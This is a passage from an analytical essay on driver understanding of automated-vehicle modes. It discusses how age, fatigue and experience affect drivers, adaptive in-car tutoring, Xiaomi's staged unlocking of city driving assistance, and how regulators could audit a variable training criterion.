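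- NC State's *Older Adults No Slower Than Young Adults at Taking Control* reports a study in which older adults took control as quickly as young ones. Clark, in *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation*, a thesis on the same research, found that older drivers benefited more than younger ones from longer notice.

Broad age groups also hide differences. *Should older people be considered a homogeneous group* (2021) tested 39 older drivers in a simulated Level 3 car and found that those aged 60 to 69 performed better than those aged 70 and over.

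Tiredness can change during a single drive, so a test the commuter passes in the morning may not show how well she will understand the car at midnight. *Research on the age friendly adaptive interaction design* found that fatigue affected older people's situation awareness and their sense of control in automated vehicles. Displays that adapted to the user reduced this effect. When people were very tired, layered information and continuing feedback made their responses faster and more accurate. These findings concern awareness of the whole situation, so they are only indirect evidence about whether drivers can tell which mode the car is in.

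*Learning From Drivers* cites research showing that activities that demand a lot of attention lengthen take-overs, and that fixed time limits do not suit changing conditions. A car could give more notice to a driver watching a video than to one looking at the road, but only if it detects the problem early enough. For sudden failures, the criterion therefore has to assume the slower response.

### Experience and role

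*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* reports that experience with a system helps people understand their role. But years of ownership are a poor substitute for a test of what people understand. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* cites a survey in which only 42% of adaptive cruise control owners knew about the three limits the survey mentioned. In a more recent survey, 47% of owners had misconceptions, such as believing that the system has no difficulty with bends or stationary vehicles.

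The kind of experience matters as well as the amount. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) had 12 people each supervise a simulated armed robot on 15 missions. The robot's shooting was poor on five missions, moderate on five and good on five, and the order varied between people. The operators could take over when they thought this would save time. Those who began with the poor robot took over more often in the later, better conditions than those who began with the good one. Freedy and colleagues concluded that a bad start had made operators insensitive to later improvements.

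Over the missions, operators also got better at compensating for the poor robot by moving it closer to its targets. They hardly improved with the moderate robot, perhaps because its weaknesses were harder to recognise. The experiment is suggestive at most, since only about two people were assigned to each order. But it gives a reason to retrain users when a system improves as well as when it gets worse, because they may keep compensating for a weakness it no longer has.

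Professionals also bring past experience with automation to new systems. Scheff, Phillips and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than two dozen US Navy and Marine pilots for *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training*. All 11 who had used early cockpit automation said it had affected their trust, because it was unreliable or did things they didn't expect. Pilots who had used newer systems were typically more willing to let the automation act while they supervised. Pilots also said they could regain trust through practice, often after discovering that they had misunderstood the system.

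These pilots wanted to practise with new technology in a simulator before they used it in the air. The alternative is "adventure training", in which a crew first uses a new system on a live flight and explores it without a set plan. An air force can require simulator practice and pay for it, but a carmaker can't expect the same of every buyer. The criterion for professionals can therefore be stricter for practical reasons, as well as because of the possible harm. Instructors need an even stricter criterion because they are supposed to catch their trainees' mistakes. On Asiana 214, the instructor probably missed the trainee's change of mode.

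Training improves some parts of understanding more than others. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) found that drivers trained in adaptive cruise control were more aware of the system's state while driving than drivers without that training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Training Drivers for ADAS* (2025) describes two experiments on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). All types of training generally improved knowledge; training with feedback worked best, and training in a car worked better than videos. But there was no evidence that any type significantly improved decisions to switch a system off where it would not work reliably. A driver who passes a knowledge test may therefore still leave the system on where it is unreliable.

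There is much less evidence on which users benefit most from training. In *A methodological framework for evaluating ADAS training for older drivers*, Pełka and Rodak (2026) had 25 people try simulator training designed for drivers aged 50 and over. They focused on whether the training was practical and how participants viewed it, so the study does not show whether older drivers learn more or less from it than younger ones.

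### Adapting lessons to the driver

*Designing a naturalistic in car tutor system for the initial use* analysed videos of ordinary driving lessons and found that instructors adapted their feedback to the student and the situation, and their tasks to the student. A car could make some of the same adjustments.

**Fading help.** The car might explain each new mode in full at first, give only a short reminder once the commuter has responded correctly several times, and later prompt her only after a mistake. This would also show whether she can manage with less help. *First encounters with the automated vehicle* compared a tutorial during the first drive with the same lesson beforehand. It used four-component instructional design, in which teachers normally reduce support as learners improve. But the study compared the timing of the lesson, so its good results cannot show how much fading helps.

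The trial of the digital tutor ended all support after the first hour. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that drivers may need support for longer, though not continuously. They propose that the tutor mention rare situations when drivers meet common ones that resemble them. For example, worn lane markings in August could prompt a reminder about snow-covered markings.

Giving lessons after errors concentrates teaching on the people who need it. A driver who misreads 5% of 500 mode changes a year would trigger 25 lessons, while one who misreads 0.2% would trigger one. But the car can react only to errors it detects. If a driver looks away in Level 2, the car may need to ask her which mode is active before choosing a suitable lesson.

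Lessons should also cover unnecessary caution, which remained a problem among the digital tutor's users. One difficult scene in that trial was a junction the car could handle. Participants worried that nearby houses would block its cameras, a sensible concern because nobody had told them how far the cameras could see. More precise information about this limit might have helped them more than another reminder that the car had limits.

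The car should postpone lessons, but not urgent warnings, while the driver is busy. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) tested whether novices could learn high-performance driving by watching an AI driving coach. The type of explanation and whether people saw or heard it affected how overloaded they were and how much they learned. The study recommends balancing completeness against complexity and fitting explanations to the context.

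The right amount of information depends on the situation and the driver. In *Impacts of information quantity and display formats on driving behaviors* (2024), showing four messages instead of three improved driving when a rear-end collision was a risk, but worsened it during lane changes. The effects also varied with the drivers' experience and occupation. When the commuter's car is in Level 3, a traffic jam could be a good time to teach her about Level 2, since the car is watching the road for her. The lesson would have to stop at once if the car asked her to take over.

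**Retraining after updates and gaps.** The car can record when the commuter last used Level 3 and which software version she used. After an update that changes a mode, or several months without using Level 3, the car could ask her one or two questions before she activates it again. If she answers incorrectly, the car could explain the change and let her practise in easy conditions. The National Academies also recommend asking users for feedback after software updates, which could reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to test for.

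### Unlocking functions in stages

A carmaker can also keep a difficult function locked until the driver has used simpler ones. Xiaomi did this in China with its city-street driving assistance. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Auto Plans to Lower Safety Mileage Requirement for Assisted Driving*, drivers first had to cover a set distance using adaptive cruise control, lane centring and motorway navigation assistance. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Lowers Smart Driving Threshold by 70%* reports that Xiaomi set the distance at 1,000 km in 2024 and cut it to 300 km in February 2026, after many users complained that it was too long.

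Driving a set distance gives drivers time to get used to the controls, but it doesn't show what they understand. If an average trip is 20 km, 1,000 km takes 50 trips and 300 km takes 15. If a system limit appears on one trip in 500, a driver would have about a 10% chance of meeting it in 1,000 km and about a 3% chance in 300 km. Many kilometres on quiet motorways could even lead drivers to trust the system too much just before they start using it among cyclists and pedestrians.

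Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest introducing each new system only after the driver has used the previous one safely for a set distance, such as 500 km. Requiring safe use is an improvement, but Plum and Shi point out that behaving appropriately for a mode does not prove the driver is aware of it. A better rule would require some practice, questions about who must watch the road, and decisions about when to switch the system off. The AAA Foundation's results suggest that drivers could pass the questions and still need more practice with the decisions.

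### Objections to a variable criterion

Requiring older drivers to pass a harder test would penalise many capable people. The spread of times in Martinez and Huang's study implies that a randomly chosen older participant would be faster than a randomly chosen younger one about 18% of the time. It would be fairer to tolerate the same risk for everyone and measure the ability that matters, such as how quickly a person responds. Slower drivers could then get earlier warnings or a lower maximum speed in Level 3, and would not have to know more than everyone else. Giving all drivers longer notice would reduce the need for separate treatment.

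A car that adapts to the driver has to record her mistakes, and perhaps her gaze and tiredness. She might reasonably worry that an insurer or employer will see these records. The car could process these records on board, delete the video and keep only a list of lessons and results. This would protect her privacy but make it harder to pool evidence across drivers. Makers could collect that evidence from volunteers instead, although people who agree to monitoring may be more careful than those who refuse.

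Drivers could learn to get round an adaptive system, as drivers observed by Mueller and colleagues did with attention reminders. They could also memorise quiz answers or cover a required distance on empty roads. Varying the questions and timing makes this harder, but it also makes results harder to compare, because one driver may get easier questions than another. To make results more comparable, a maker can test each question on a large sample and choose sets of similar difficulty.

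When the criterion changes with the driver, the weather and the software, an inspector may struggle to establish what a given driver had to achieve. Xiaomi's change shows how easily a requirement can change for commercial reasons. Gasgoo describes the change as a balance between user feedback and business considerations, not as the result of a test showing that drivers are ready after 300 km.

Regulators could fix the tolerated harm and the formula, and let only the inputs vary. They could also set a minimum for every user, such as knowing who has to watch the road in each mode. Adaptation could then change the amount of help and practice, but not remove this requirement. The maker would record every change to the criterion, with the date, software version and reason. The National Academies similarly recommend tracking software changes and their unintended effects on people.

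Outsiders need access to such records to check them. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman asked the road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. European approval of the company's driver assistance was based on a safety file that Tesla had asked to keep confidential. Secrecy would be especially harmful for a risk-based criterion because the maker supplies many of the inputs. If the maker estimates that 1% of misreadings go unrecovered when the true figure is 10%, the formula will allow ten times too many misreadings, and any driver who meets the criterion could still be running ten times the tolerated risk.
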